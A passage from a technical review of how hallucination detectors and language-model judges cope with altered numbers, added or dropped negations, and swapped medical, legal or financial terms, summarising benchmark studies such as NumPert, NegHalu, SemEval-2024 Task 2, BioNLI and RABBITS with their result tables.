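Aarnes and Setty also read the intermediate reasoning of Gemini and Qwen3. The models often treated a minus sign as a typing error, or filled in a masked number from the evidence and then judged the completed claim. In one case, Gemini treated the gap between $330,000 and $300,000 as a minor discrepancy. In another, Qwen3 mentioned the correct figure of 23,000 veterans 198 times without reaching the right verdict.

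Adding two ordinary examples to the prompt often made detection worse. Llama's detection rate for numbers in words fell from 69% to 46%, while it accepted slightly more of the unaltered true claims. The prompt with altered examples helped, though Aarnes and Setty report it only for Qwen3 and Gemini. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3's detection rate rose from 16% to 68% on masked numbers, from 43% to 76% on negative numbers and from 59% to 74% on numbers in words. Gemini without reasoning also improved on negative numbers, but barely on masked ones (from 26% to 29%).

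All the altered examples in that prompt had the answer "false", which may have biased the models toward that answer in general. Qwen3 without reasoning rejected 38% of the correct ranges with the zero-shot prompt and 56% with the new one. Gemini with reasoning accepted 72% of the unaltered true claims before the prompt change and 63% after it.

### Sensitivity to numbers, or a preference for "false"?

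NumPert measures robustness by the change in accuracy between a true claim and the same claim with a wrong number. The correct answer is "true" in the first case and "false" in the second, so the measure also depends on which answer a model tends to give. A model that always answered "false" would go from 0% to 100% accuracy and appear extremely robust without using the numbers at all. GPT-5's accuracy rose by ten points when the numbers were wrong, largely because it had rejected 24% of the original true claims.

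NumPert's results allow a fairer comparison because the same 213 true claims appear in two versions, one with the correct number written in words and one with a number in words that is 10% too high. Rejecting the first version counts as a false alarm, and rejecting the second counts as a detection. The detection rate minus the false alarm rate is the net share of claims that a model rejects because the value changed. The zero-shot results for six of the models are below, with the difference calculated from the published accuracies.

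| Model | Reported change in accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −28.6 | 56.8% | 7.0% | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o | −6.8 | 73.2% | 19.7% | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −18.8 | 68.5% | 13.6% | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | −7.8 | 78.2% | 15.0% | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.9 | 83.6% | 20.2% | 63.4 |
| GPT-5 | +10.2 | 86.4% | 23.0% | 63.4 |

GPT-5 still does better than GPT-4o-mini, but its lead shrinks from 30 points to 14. Qwen3 and Gemini match GPT-5, although their reported changes in accuracy look quite different. With so few claims, gaps of a few points could be due to chance. Even the best models were far from reliably separating right numbers from wrong ones, and a 10% error in a dose or an invoice can matter.

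The ranking of the alterations also changes when rejections of correct numbers are counted. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 93% of the wrong ranges and GPT-4o 91%, but Gemini also rejected 56% of the correct ranges and GPT-4o 45%, so ranges seem easy only when judged by detection alone. Some rejections of correct ranges may be reasonable, because replacing an exact figure with a range can produce an odd sentence. One published example turns "over 30 million filed" into "over 25–35 million filed".

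The masked numbers are the weakest part of the design. "The stadium has a seating capacity of ######" gives no number, so the claim is arguably neither true nor false. A model that fills the gap from the evidence gives an answer the experimenters didn't want, but it hasn't missed a wrong number. In a real summary, a simple text search would find the hash signs. Negative numbers are more realistic, since a lost or added minus sign can turn a profit into a loss. But the test has only 51, all percentages, and a minus sign in ordinary prose is easy to mistake for a stray hyphen.

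The 604 claims that were false from the start tell us little about how the models handle numbers, because they stay false whatever happens to the number. The larger models rejected well over 90% of them in most conditions.

### Newer models and trained checkers

A follow-up study, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026), found much the same pattern in a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. The model rejected 86% of the wrong numbers written in words and 93% of the wrong ranges, but only 39% of the negative numbers and 17% of the masked ones. Its average over all six alterations was 74%, and would be roughly 87% without the masked numbers.

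In the same study, Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a smaller language model, on ordinary true and false claims from QuanTemp. It then accepted 96% of the original true claims but rejected only 6–13% of the altered ones, depending on the alteration. Before this training, it had rejected 70% of the claims with wrong numbers written in words and 87% of those with random numbers. Training on labelled claims had taught it to accept almost any claim that resembled a true one. An entailment classifier trained on pairs without such altered claims could easily learn to do the same, although it differs from Qwen3 in size and architecture.

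Adding altered claims to the training data raised the average detection rate to 98%, with false alarms on about 9% of the harmless alterations. But the improvement didn't carry over to a slightly different task. The VitaminC dataset pairs a claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. Aarnes and Setty selected 5,227 cases in which the edit changed a number and reversed the correct verdict. Without this training, Qwen3-8B judged both versions correctly in 84% of the cases, while the model trained on altered claims did so in only 54%. The trained model tended to accept numbers that were merely close, such as $24.9 million as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million".

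A model trained on VitaminC itself got both versions right in 97% of the cases. Detectors such as SummaC and the early version of HHEM may therefore handle wrong numbers better than the classifiers of 2018 and 2019 did, because their training data included VitaminC, and nearly half of that dataset's real edits change a number. However, the Qwen3 model trained only on VitaminC reached 81% on the QuanTemp test, where the evidence is typically about 535 words long instead of 26, so good results on short evidence may not hold for whole documents.

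A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that test MiniCheck, HHEM, AlignScore or a DeBERTa classifier on altered numbers, though some may exist.

### Which changes are hardest

Small errors are harder to detect than large ones. In the follow-up study, the untrained Qwen3-8B was right on 88% of the claims whose number had changed by up to 10%, and on 97% of those with a change of more than 100%. The true gap may be wider, since about 70% of the altered claims were already false before the change and a model could reject them for other reasons. The gap fits the roughly logarithmic scale on which language models represent numbers.

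NumPert's test of numbers written as words introduces a small error and also changes the notation, so it can't show which of the two causes the misses. GPT-4o detected 91% of the random numbers, which stayed in digits, but only 73% of the wrong numbers written as words. For GPT-5, the rates were 89% and 86%.

Errors of scale, such as 250 mg for 25 mg or "billion" for "million", should be comparatively easy to detect, but neither study by Aarnes and Setty reports them separately, and a random replacement with the same number of digits can't turn 25 into 250. There is even less evidence on wrong units. None of the six alterations swaps milligrams for grams, and the 2026 study lists unit conversion and date arithmetic among the things it did not test.

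For rounded numbers and ranges, false alarms are often the bigger problem. The models in NumPert's main zero-shot tests rejected 19–39% of correctly rounded numbers and 20–56% of correct ranges. Summaries often round figures, so a detector with these error rates would give many needless warnings.

Derived figures are probably the hardest, at least for entailment classifiers. In one of EQUATE's arithmetic problems, the premise might be that Gary had 73 dollars and spent 55 on a pet snake, and the correct hypothesis that he has 18 dollars left. Incorrect hypotheses give a number close to 18. None of the nine classifiers scored above 51%, where guessing gives 50%, and BERT scored 42%. News stories also require derived figures, though less obviously. One premise names two suspects, aged 16 and 17, and the correct hypothesis mentions "two teen suspects", so a system has to recognize the ages as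 teenage and count the people.

NumPert contains no test of this kind, but summaries often include totals and differences that don't appear in their sources. If a record lists a dose of 25 mg twice daily, a summary may correctly give the daily total as 50 mg or wrongly give it as 75 mg, and neither number is in the record.

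## Experiments with negation and reversed meaning

Suppose the patient record also states, "Kidney function remained stable." A summary could turn this into "Kidney function did not change", which is correct, or "Kidney function did not remain stable", which reverses the meaning. Both claims add "not", so a detector that treats the word as a warning sign will flag both. A detector that relies on shared words may get both wrong, because the false claim repeats almost the whole source sentence and the correct one doesn't. A useful test therefore needs both negations that reverse the meaning and ones that preserve it.

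### Sentence pairs in which the negation matters

The stress test by Naik and colleagues added an irrelevant negation to every hypothesis, so a model could pass by ignoring the extra words. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, studied negations that affect the answer. They first measured how common negation is, and found it in 9–30% of sentences across collections of general English, 23% of MultiNLI's sentences and only 1% of SNLI's, whose captions mostly describe what a photo shows.

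They then read 100 pairs containing a negation from each dataset and judged whether removing the negation would change the label. Removing it would make no difference in 52% of the MultiNLI pairs and 48% of the SNLI pairs. For example, the statement that a man with no shirt is performing with a baton entails that he is doing things with a baton, whether or not he is wearing a shirt. In MultiNLI, the negation mattered in 76% of the contradictory pairs, but in only 22% of the entailed pairs and 17% of the neutral ones. A model can do well on such data by ignoring most negations and treating the rest as signs of contradiction.

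For a harder test, Hossain and colleagues took 500 pairs from each dataset and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. They labelled the resulting 1,500 pairs per dataset by hand, because the old label doesn't determine the new one. For example, "Two people are working on computers" entails "Two people are near the computers". Negating the second sentence makes the pair a contradiction, but negating the first makes it neutral, since people can be near computers without working on them.

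| Model | SNLI, original | SNLI, negated | MultiNLI, original | MultiNLI, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.9% | 44.4% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| XLNet | 90.6% | 51.5% | 86.7% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa | 91.6% | 51.9% | 87.9% | 66.7% |
| Always the most common label | 33.8% | 56.5% | 35.5% | 39.3% |

On the SNLI pairs, all three models did worse than a program that always answers "neutral". They did not have this problem with the negations already in the original datasets, presumably because few of those affect the label.

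The drop is probably smaller for hallucination detection, because a model that answers "contradiction" when the right label is neutral would still flag the claim. Neutral is the right label for 62% of the SNLI pairs in which only the premise has a negation. The accuracies don't show how many of the errors were harmless in this way. The data also contains a few labelling mistakes. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) points out one in a set of pairs that Hossain and colleagues built in the same way from RTE, an older and much smaller dataset.

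### Training models to notice negation

Hossain and colleagues added 70% of the new pairs to the training data and tested the models on the rest. Accuracy rose from 43–53% to 69–75% on the SNLI pairs, but only from about 64% to 66–70% on the MultiNLI pairs. They suggested that these models may be unable to learn the intricacies of negation in longer and more varied text. That is a strong conclusion to draw from about 1,050 added pairs, or 0.3% of MultiNLI's training set, when McCoy and colleagues added about 8% to repair the word-overlap shortcut. Still, a similar number of pairs produced a large gain on SNLI, so the variety of the sentences probably explains some of the difference.

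Models learn regular patterns of negation much more easily. In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2020) found that BERT classifiers did poorly on eight sets of logic problems, but mastered them after a few minutes of further training without losing accuracy on the usual benchmarks. *ScoNe* (2023) describes a similar result for negations that reverse the relation between a general term and a specific one. Metoprolol is a beta blocker, so a patient who took metoprolol took a beta blocker. Negation reverses the inference. A patient who took no beta blocker took no metoprolol, but a patient who took no metoprolol may have taken another beta blocker. BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI failed on such pairs, but succeeded after training on examples of them.

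A more general approach is to teach the encoder about negation before it learns entailment. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) used rules to reverse the meaning of sentences from Wikipedia, then trained BERT and RoBERTa to tell whether a sentence was the real continuation of the one before it. For example, after "The computer screen stayed blank", "It didn't display any images" is a plausible continuation and "It displayed some images" is not. On Hossain and colleagues' pairs, this training barely helped RoBERTa-large, which rose from 56.0% to 56.5% on SNLI and stayed at 69.9% on MultiNLI. BERT gained somewhat more. The 2021 paper that found the labelling mistake also reported only slight gains on these two sets, using an earlier method.

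Rezaei and Blanco also used CondaQA, a question-answering dataset in which people rewrote Wikipedia passages containing a negation, either paraphrasing the negation or removing it. Without the additional training, RoBERTa answered a question correctly for both the original and the paraphrased passage in 62% of cases, but for both the original and the passage without the negation in only 46%. With the training, these figures rose to 67% and 50%. The model thus handled new wording better than changed meaning, although answering questions is a different task from checking claims.

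Earlier work had obtained much larger gains for a different kind of scorer, BLEURT, which compares a generated sentence with a reference sentence written by a person. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh, 2023), a standard version of BLEURT gives 0.67 to a sentence that means the opposite of the reference. The paper introduces CANNOT, a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs, half with reversed meanings and half with harmless paraphrases. Without the paraphrases, a model could learn to penalise every change. The researchers trained a very small version of BLEURT, which they called NegBLEURT, on these pairs and human ratings of translations.

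On a benchmark of translations with planted errors, NegBLEURT's sensitivity to negation (the weighted drop in score when a translation contains the error) was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for standard BLEURT. For opposite words it was 0.38, compared with 0.09. NegBLEURT was also more sensitive to some errors unrelated to negation, such as misspellings (0.28, compared with 0.06) and replaced names (0.38, compared with 0.20). But it hardly improved on changed numbers (0.09, compared with 0.05) and gave the same scores when neighbouring words were swapped. It also needs a reference sentence, so it can't replace an entailment model that checks a summary against a long source.

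### Reversals without "not"

Many reversals contain no separate negation word. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) tested a RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI and on pairs from Hossain and colleagues. The classifier did considerably worse when a word such as "nobody" expressed the negation than when the sentence contained a separate "not". The classifiers in the study also chose "entailment" more often when the hypothesis contained no negation. This could make a dropped negation harder to detect, though the correct labels may also have differed between hypotheses with and without negation.

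Entailment models have similar problems with antonyms and swapped roles, as the stress tests and HANS showed. These errors are hard to detect by comparing word counts. For example, a contract clause saying "the seller compensates the buyer" contains the same words as one saying "the buyer compensates the seller."

Changing a condition or exception can also reverse an instruction. "Do not open the valve unless the pressure exceeds 5 bar" becomes dangerous if "unless" is changed to "if". If an insurance policy covers "all water damage except flooding", a summary that says it covers "all water damage" is false, even though every word comes from the source. A model that relies on word overlap is likely to accept this summary, as models did with the dropped conditions in HANS.

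Changing "must" to "may" raises a different problem, because in standard logics of obligation anything required is also permitted. "The tenant may give 30 days' notice" therefore follows from "The tenant must give 30 days' notice", but an ordinary reader would take the summary to mean that notice is optional. An entailment model could correctly accept the summary, and a more accurate model might accept it with more confidence. Catching this error requires labelling weakened duties as unsupported in the training data, or checking for them separately.

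### Language models as judges of negated claims

General language models also did poorly on these tests at first. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports low scores for GPT-3-generation models on most entailment benchmarks that focus on negation, including Hossain and colleagues' pairs.

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested hallucination detection directly. They built their dataset, NegHalu, from existing collections of hallucinated and faithful answers, dialogue replies, summaries and biographies. GPT-4o inserted one "not" into each claim to reverse its label, so faithful claims became hallucinations and vice versa. Three further runs of GPT-4o had to approve both the edit and the new label. The researchers kept 1,950 of the 6,257 items, read them all, and corrected 29.

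The experiments tested four open models with four to eight billion parameters. The table covers the 1,200 items on question answering, dialogue and summaries. Half of these items are hallucinated, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts of correct verdicts, and they count any failure to accept a faithful claim as a false alarm.

| Model | Accuracy, original claims | Accuracy, negated claims | Detection rate, negated claims | False-alarm rate, negated claims |
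|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.4% | 48.5% | 84.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.6% | 50.7% | 70.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.0% | 51.4% | 96.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.3% | 42.0% | 77.8% | 93.8% |

None of the models could usefully tell a correct negated claim from a wrong one. Mistral caught nearly every hallucination only because it flagged nearly everything. Llama 2's accuracy on the question-answering items was already close to chance before the edit and hardly changed after it, which Seo and colleagues describe as robustness. On the biographies, accuracy fell from 59–68% to 46–50% across the four models.

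Neither more examples in the prompt nor step-by-step reasoning reliably helped. Llama 3's accuracy on the negated claims stayed at 51% with two or four examples, with or without written reasoning. The researchers also replaced about a tenth of the edits with less direct forms such as "hardly", "fails to" and "impossible". Accuracy rose on some tasks and fell on others, but with so few changed items, the result is weak evidence about these forms in particular.

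Some of the false alarms may come from the way the dataset was made. Adding "not" turns a hallucination into a supported claim only if the source contradicts the original. If a record never mentions smoking, both "The patient smokes" and "The patient does not smoke" lack support. The checks should have removed many such cases, but GPT-4o did most of the checking. A judge could also reject a true denial because it doesn't answer the question, such as "She was not born in Leeds" in reply to "Where was she born?"

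The four models are small, and all predate 2026. More recent models still make mistakes with negation, at least when answering questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Averaged over the benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. These are unusual questions, and a judge that is given the source doesn't need to come up with an alternative answer. The results are a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem, but they don't provide an error rate for hallucination detection.

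### Harmless changes to long summaries

Mujahid and colleagues designed their stress test to measure false alarms. They used human-written summaries of long documents: 260 for science-fiction stories, 351 for judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 100 for questions answered from computer-science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways that should have kept it correct, so a reliable detector would give both versions about the same score.

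Four of the six metrics were the two versions of SummaC, AlignScore and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck. The other two were BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to a summary given the source, and UniEval, a T5-based model that treats evaluation as question answering. The table gives the average scores for the legal summaries.

| Change to the summary | BARTScore | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv | AlignScore | UniEval | MiniCheck |
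|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Paraphrased | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Simpler sentences | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Synonyms | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Shortened | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated source sentence added | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
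| Negations added | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

MiniCheck and UniEval were stable under most edits, but their scores fell by more than half when GPT-4o added negations. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the average legal summary would go from accepted to rejected. Synonyms had little effect on any metric except BARTScore, but GPT-4o was told to replace only common words, so this result doesn't show how the metrics handle technical terms.

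MiniCheck's score fell most on the legal texts, from 0.84 to 0.40, compared with 0.56 to 0.30 for fiction and 0.32 to 0.19 for computer science. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that the model may be poorly suited to legal language. But the legal summaries also started with the highest scores, and the proportional drops were closer, at 52% for legal texts, 46% for fiction and 41% for computer science. UniEval's score fell by slightly more than half in all three fields. The effect of legal language is clearer for AlignScore, whose score fell by about a quarter on the legal texts and hardly changed on the others.

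A more serious problem is that many of the negated summaries may really have been wrong. As a check, the researchers used a DeBERTa entailment model to compare each rewritten sentence with the original summary. It labelled 54–68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradictions, but only about 5% or fewer in the others. The researchers argue that this is expected when an edit introduces negations, and that a summary can keep its overall meaning even if single sentences appear to contradict the original. The DeBERTa model may also have reacted to the word "not" itself.

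However, their published example contains real reversals. GPT-4o changed a statement that a difficulty had motivated the use of deep learning to say that the difficulty "has not discouraged" it, which is reasonably close. But it also changed a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations to say that they do not. Language models seem unreliable both at preserving meaning and at reversing it. When Rezaei and Blanco asked GPT-4 to reverse sentences, it kept making other changes that preserved the original meaning.

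Some of the drop in MiniCheck's score may therefore be correct detection, and AlignScore's steady scores on fiction and computer science could mean it missed errors. Checking this would require human labels for the rewritten sentences. The other six edits were not meant to introduce errors, so the study cannot provide a detection rate for them either.

The summaries' scores before GPT-4o edited them suggest that false alarms are common even without added negations. The expert-written fiction summaries are presumably mostly accurate, but they averaged only 0.13 on SummaC-ZS and 0.18 on AlignScore. With a threshold of 0.5, either metric would probably flag most of them.

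## Experiments with replaced technical terms

Mujahid and colleagues tested synonyms only for common words. Technical terms are harder because a detector has to accept synonyms and reject similar terms that mean something else.

| Term in the source | Claim should pass with | Claim should fail with |
|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol tartrate | Lopressor | Metoprolol succinate |
| Hyperkalaemia | High blood potassium | Hypokalaemia |
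| Plaintiff | Claimant | Defendant |
| Gross margin | Gross profit margin | Net margin |

Metoprolol succinate is a slow-release form of the drug, which patients usually take once a day instead of twice. Gross margin is the share of sales left after the direct cost of the goods, and net margin is the share left after all costs. If a company has a gross margin of 40% and a net margin of 8%, a summary that calls the 40% its net margin makes the company look five times as profitable as it is.

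Spelling does not reliably show whether a replacement term changes the meaning. A detector that relies on matching words or characters will tend to accept "hypokalaemia" in place of its opposite, "hyperkalaemia", and reject "Lopressor", a brand name for metoprolol tartrate that shares no words with it.

Embeddings solve only part of the problem. A model trained on enough pharmacology text should give Lopressor and metoprolol similar vectors, because embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear. But doctors write about high and low potassium in much the same sentences, and lawyers mention plaintiffs and defendants together. These pairs can also end up with similar vectors, although confusing them reverses the meaning.

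Tests of these models can also mistake a different term for a synonym. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, attacked four BERT-style encoders trained on biomedical, scientific or clinical text. They used five tasks, including MedNLI, a set of about 14,000 medical sentence pairs with the usual three entailment labels. Replacing whole words lowered scores by an average of 18.9 points, and changing single characters lowered them by an average of 21. These averages probably overstate the effect of true synonyms, because the attack programs search for the edits most likely to fool a model. Some also choose replacement words with similar embeddings, so they may replace one drug name with another. The test then counts a changed verdict as an error even though the model is right to change it.

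### Reworded statements about clinical trials

NLI4CT, a dataset of statements about clinical trial reports, comes closer to checking a claim against a source. Its premises are sections of up to about 500 tokens from 1,000 breast cancer trial reports. Experts labelled 2,400 short statements as either following from the report or contradicting it, with no neutral label. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a competition based on altered versions of these statements. Most of the alterations were generated with GPT-3.5 and corrected by hand. The examples below all start from a correct statement that a treatment lasts 14 days.

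| Alteration | Example | Meaning | Number in test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The treatment plan has a duration of 14 days | Same | 1,500 |
| Contradictory rewording | The treatment spans a year | Changed | 1,500 |
| Added definition | A definition of "lacks energy" precedes the statement | Same | 1,500 |
| Equivalent number | The treatment lasts 2 weeks | Same | 224 |
| Wrong number | The treatment lasts 3 hours | Changed | 276 |

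Jullien and colleagues calculated two scores from these statements. Let $y_i$ be an original statement, $x_i$ its altered version, and $f$ the system's verdict, with 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction. Faithfulness is

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|f(y_i)-f(x_i)\right|,$$

where the sum covers altered statements whose correct label has changed, provided that the system judged the original correctly. Consistency is

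$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\left|f(y_i)-f(x_i)\right|\bigr),$$

where the sum covers altered statements whose correct label has stayed the same.

Contradictory rewordings are always labeled as contradictions, so faithfulness is essentially a detection rate, the share of false statements that a system rejects after accepting the true version. Consistency only measures whether the verdict stays the same, whether or not it is correct. A system that always answered "entailment" would have a consistency of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.

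The added definitions also make consistency hard to interpret for hallucination detection. Statements with added definitions make up 47% of the test statements whose meaning stays the same. Jullien and colleagues treat the definitions as established facts, so a system loses points if it changes its verdict because of them. A hallucination detector arguably should flag a definition that is not in the source, even if it is true.

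Jullien and colleagues analysed 25 systems, most of them generative language models. The table lists nine of them with their macro-F1 on the 500 unaltered test statements.

| Team | Model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh Clinical NLP | GPT-4, prompted only | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| NYCU-NLP | SOLAR (10.7B) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| FZI-WIM | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
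| DFKI-NLP | Mistral 7B, with MedNLI in its training data | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| BD-NLP | DeBERTa-large | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| YNU-HPCC | DeBERTa-v3-large, with five general entailment datasets | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Puer | BioLinkBERT-large (biomedical) | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| iML | SciFive (biomedical T5) | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Concordia University | BART | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The DeBERTa systems most resemble the classifiers inside ordinary hallucination detectors. The four that used DeBERTa alone averaged 0.76 on both F1 and faithfulness, while the two GPT-4 systems averaged 0.77 on F1 and 0.91 on faithfulness. Both groups were about equally accurate on the original statements, but the DeBERTa systems missed about a quarter of the false versions and the GPT-4 systems about a tenth. The organisers' results also list a RoBERTa ensemble near the bottom, with an F1 of 0.57, but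 Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi (2024), in *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, attribute that score to a prompted Flan-T5 model, so it is not evidence against RoBERTa classifiers.

The systems had more trouble with rewording that kept the meaning than with false statements. Among the ten systems with the highest F1, faithfulness averaged 0.84 and consistency 0.75. *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Liu and Thoma, 2024) describes a system that tied for first on F1 but came twelfth on consistency. The system took a majority vote over several lines of reasoning for each statement, but this raised consistency by less than a point over a single line of reasoning. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team's SOLAR system tended to take shortcuts, especially when an edit kept the meaning.

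Across the 25 systems, those with higher faithfulness usually had higher consistency too (rank correlation 0.71), so a system does not seem to have to sacrifice one for the other. But the competition did not isolate technical terms. The paraphrases change vocabulary and grammar together, and replacing 14 days with a year is a much cruder error than replacing hyperkalaemia with hypokalaemia.

### Replaced substances in research abstracts

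Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian (2022) tested entailment more directly in *BioNLI*. They collected biomedical abstracts whose last sentence states how one protein or chemical affects another. That sentence is the hypothesis, and the rest of the abstract is the premise. They used nine methods to generate about 27,000 false conclusions from 13,489 correct ones. Some false conclusions name a different substance of the same type, and others swap the two substances, change a number or replace a word such as "inhibition" with its opposite. To produce harder errors, they had a language model write new conclusions under constraints, such as requiring each substance to take the other's role.

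The researchers trained two biomedical encoders, PubMedBERT and BioLinkBERT, on these examples. The best overall F1 was in the mid-70s. The encoders reached 97% on simple role exchanges, on which the BERT classifier in HANS had failed completely, but only 55% on the constrained rewrites, barely better than guessing. They were trained on more of the easy errors, since the larger version of the training set has about 4,100 examples that exchange the names or positions of the two substances and only 547 constrained rewrites. Some labels are also wrong. Experts who checked 50 machine-written errors confirmed only 86% of them.

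BioNLI tests whether a detector rejects wrong technical terms, but not whether it accepts correct synonyms, because its correct hypotheses are the researchers' own conclusions with no synonyms added. When a false conclusion names a substance that is absent from the abstract, a classifier can reject it simply because the name is new. In a summary of the patient record, a classifier that did this would catch the incorrect term "hypokalaemia", but it would also wrongly reject "Lopressor", a brand name for metoprolol.

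### Brand names for generic drugs

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, tested whether models accept a different name for the same drug. Their dataset, RABBITS, contains 726 multiple-choice questions from two medical collections, MedQA and MedMCQA. They took equivalent names from RxNorm, a US government drug vocabulary, and narrowed the list to 525 pairs. A program then replaced generic names in the questions and answers with brand names, and two physicians removed questions that no longer made sense.

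Finding true equivalents was difficult. Early versions of the program sometimes used the brand name of a skin preparation for an intravenous drug, or confused a single drug with a combination product. A detector that treated every listed pair as interchangeable would miss these errors.

Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models, and the average drop across all 23 was about four percentage points. Llama 3 70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7% and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%. The figures for commercial models need some caution, because GPT-3.5 supposedly got 97% of the original questions right, well above GPT-4o. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

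When Gallifant and colleagues asked the larger models directly which brand name belonged to which generic drug, the models answered correctly more than 97% of the time. As with numbers in scientific notation, a model can have the information it needs and still fail to use it.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions instead of reasoning about the drugs. They searched Dolma, a large public training corpus, for matching runs of eight tokens, and found overlaps with 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones. Yet most models lost less accuracy on MedQA than on MedMCQA. The researchers also attribute this difference to the overlap, and a model may still recognise a memorised question after one name changes. But in that case memorisation makes the loss of accuracy smaller, so it can't easily explain why accuracy fell.

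The rarity of brand names may be a simpler explanation. In Dolma, the median generic name appears about 137,000 times and the median brand name about 700 times, so the swap usually replaces a common word with a rare one.

An exam question requires a model to recall what a drug does, which can be harder when the name is unfamiliar. An entailment model only has to recognise that the claim and the source name the same drug, which is more like the direct matching test. But smaller models did worse on that test, and DeBERTa and RoBERTa classifiers usually have a few hundred million parameters, fewer than any open model in the study. It is therefore reasonable to expect these classifiers to raise false alarms on brand names, though the four-point drop doesn't show how many. RABBITS also doesn't measure how often a model detects a wrong drug, because it never replaces a drug with a different one.

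The effect of replacing a term also varies between tasks. In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that replacing drug names with synonyms caused only modest changes when language models predicted whether two drugs interact.

### Synonyms compared with different concepts

An older study found that replacing terms affected the same models very differently depending on the task. Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, replaced disease and chemical names with synonyms and tested two BERT models pre-trained on medical text. When the models had to find disease names in a text, their F1 fell from about 0.83 to 0.35. When they had to rate the similarity of two sentences, their correlation with expert ratings rose slightly, from 0.83 to 0.84 for one model and 0.87 for the other.

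The second result is more relevant to entailment checking, because comparing two sentences is much closer to that task than finding names is, but it offers limited reassurance. For one of the models, a correlation based only on the ranking of the pairs fell from 0.81 to 0.67. The synonyms were also inexact. One published example replaces "warfarin" with "potassium warfarin", a particular salt of the drug. The researchers suspected that some replacements had made the two sentences more alike, which would raise the correlation even if the model did not recognize the synonyms.

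In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) replaced medical terms with either synonyms or different concepts. For example, they changed "colorectal cancer" to "large intestine cancer" or to a form of bladder cancer. Their classifier uses the title, abstract and other details of a medical article to label the type of study, such as a randomised trial or a case report. Different concepts lowered its F1 more than synonyms did. In the harshest test, which replaced every selected medical term with a different concept and also deleted, inserted or moved random words, the F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.57, and the classifier lost a quarter of the labels it had previously assigned correctly.

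Any such drop is a fault in this classifier, because the type of cancer a trial studies doesn't affect whether the trial is randomised. An entailment model, however, should react more strongly to replaced concepts than to synonyms, because its verdict should change when the disease changes but not when only the name does. The study is weak evidence that encoders already react this way, since some of the replacement concepts were long, awkward phrases that could have disrupted the classifier by themselves.

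The remedy does not transfer to entailment models either. Ming and colleagues replaced the medical terms in half of their training texts with general labels such as "disorder" or "chemical", which reduced the share of lost labels from 25% to 21%. Training an entailment model this way would replace both hyperkalaemia and hypokalaemia with "disorder", so the model could learn to ignore the difference between them.

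### Does training on medical text help?

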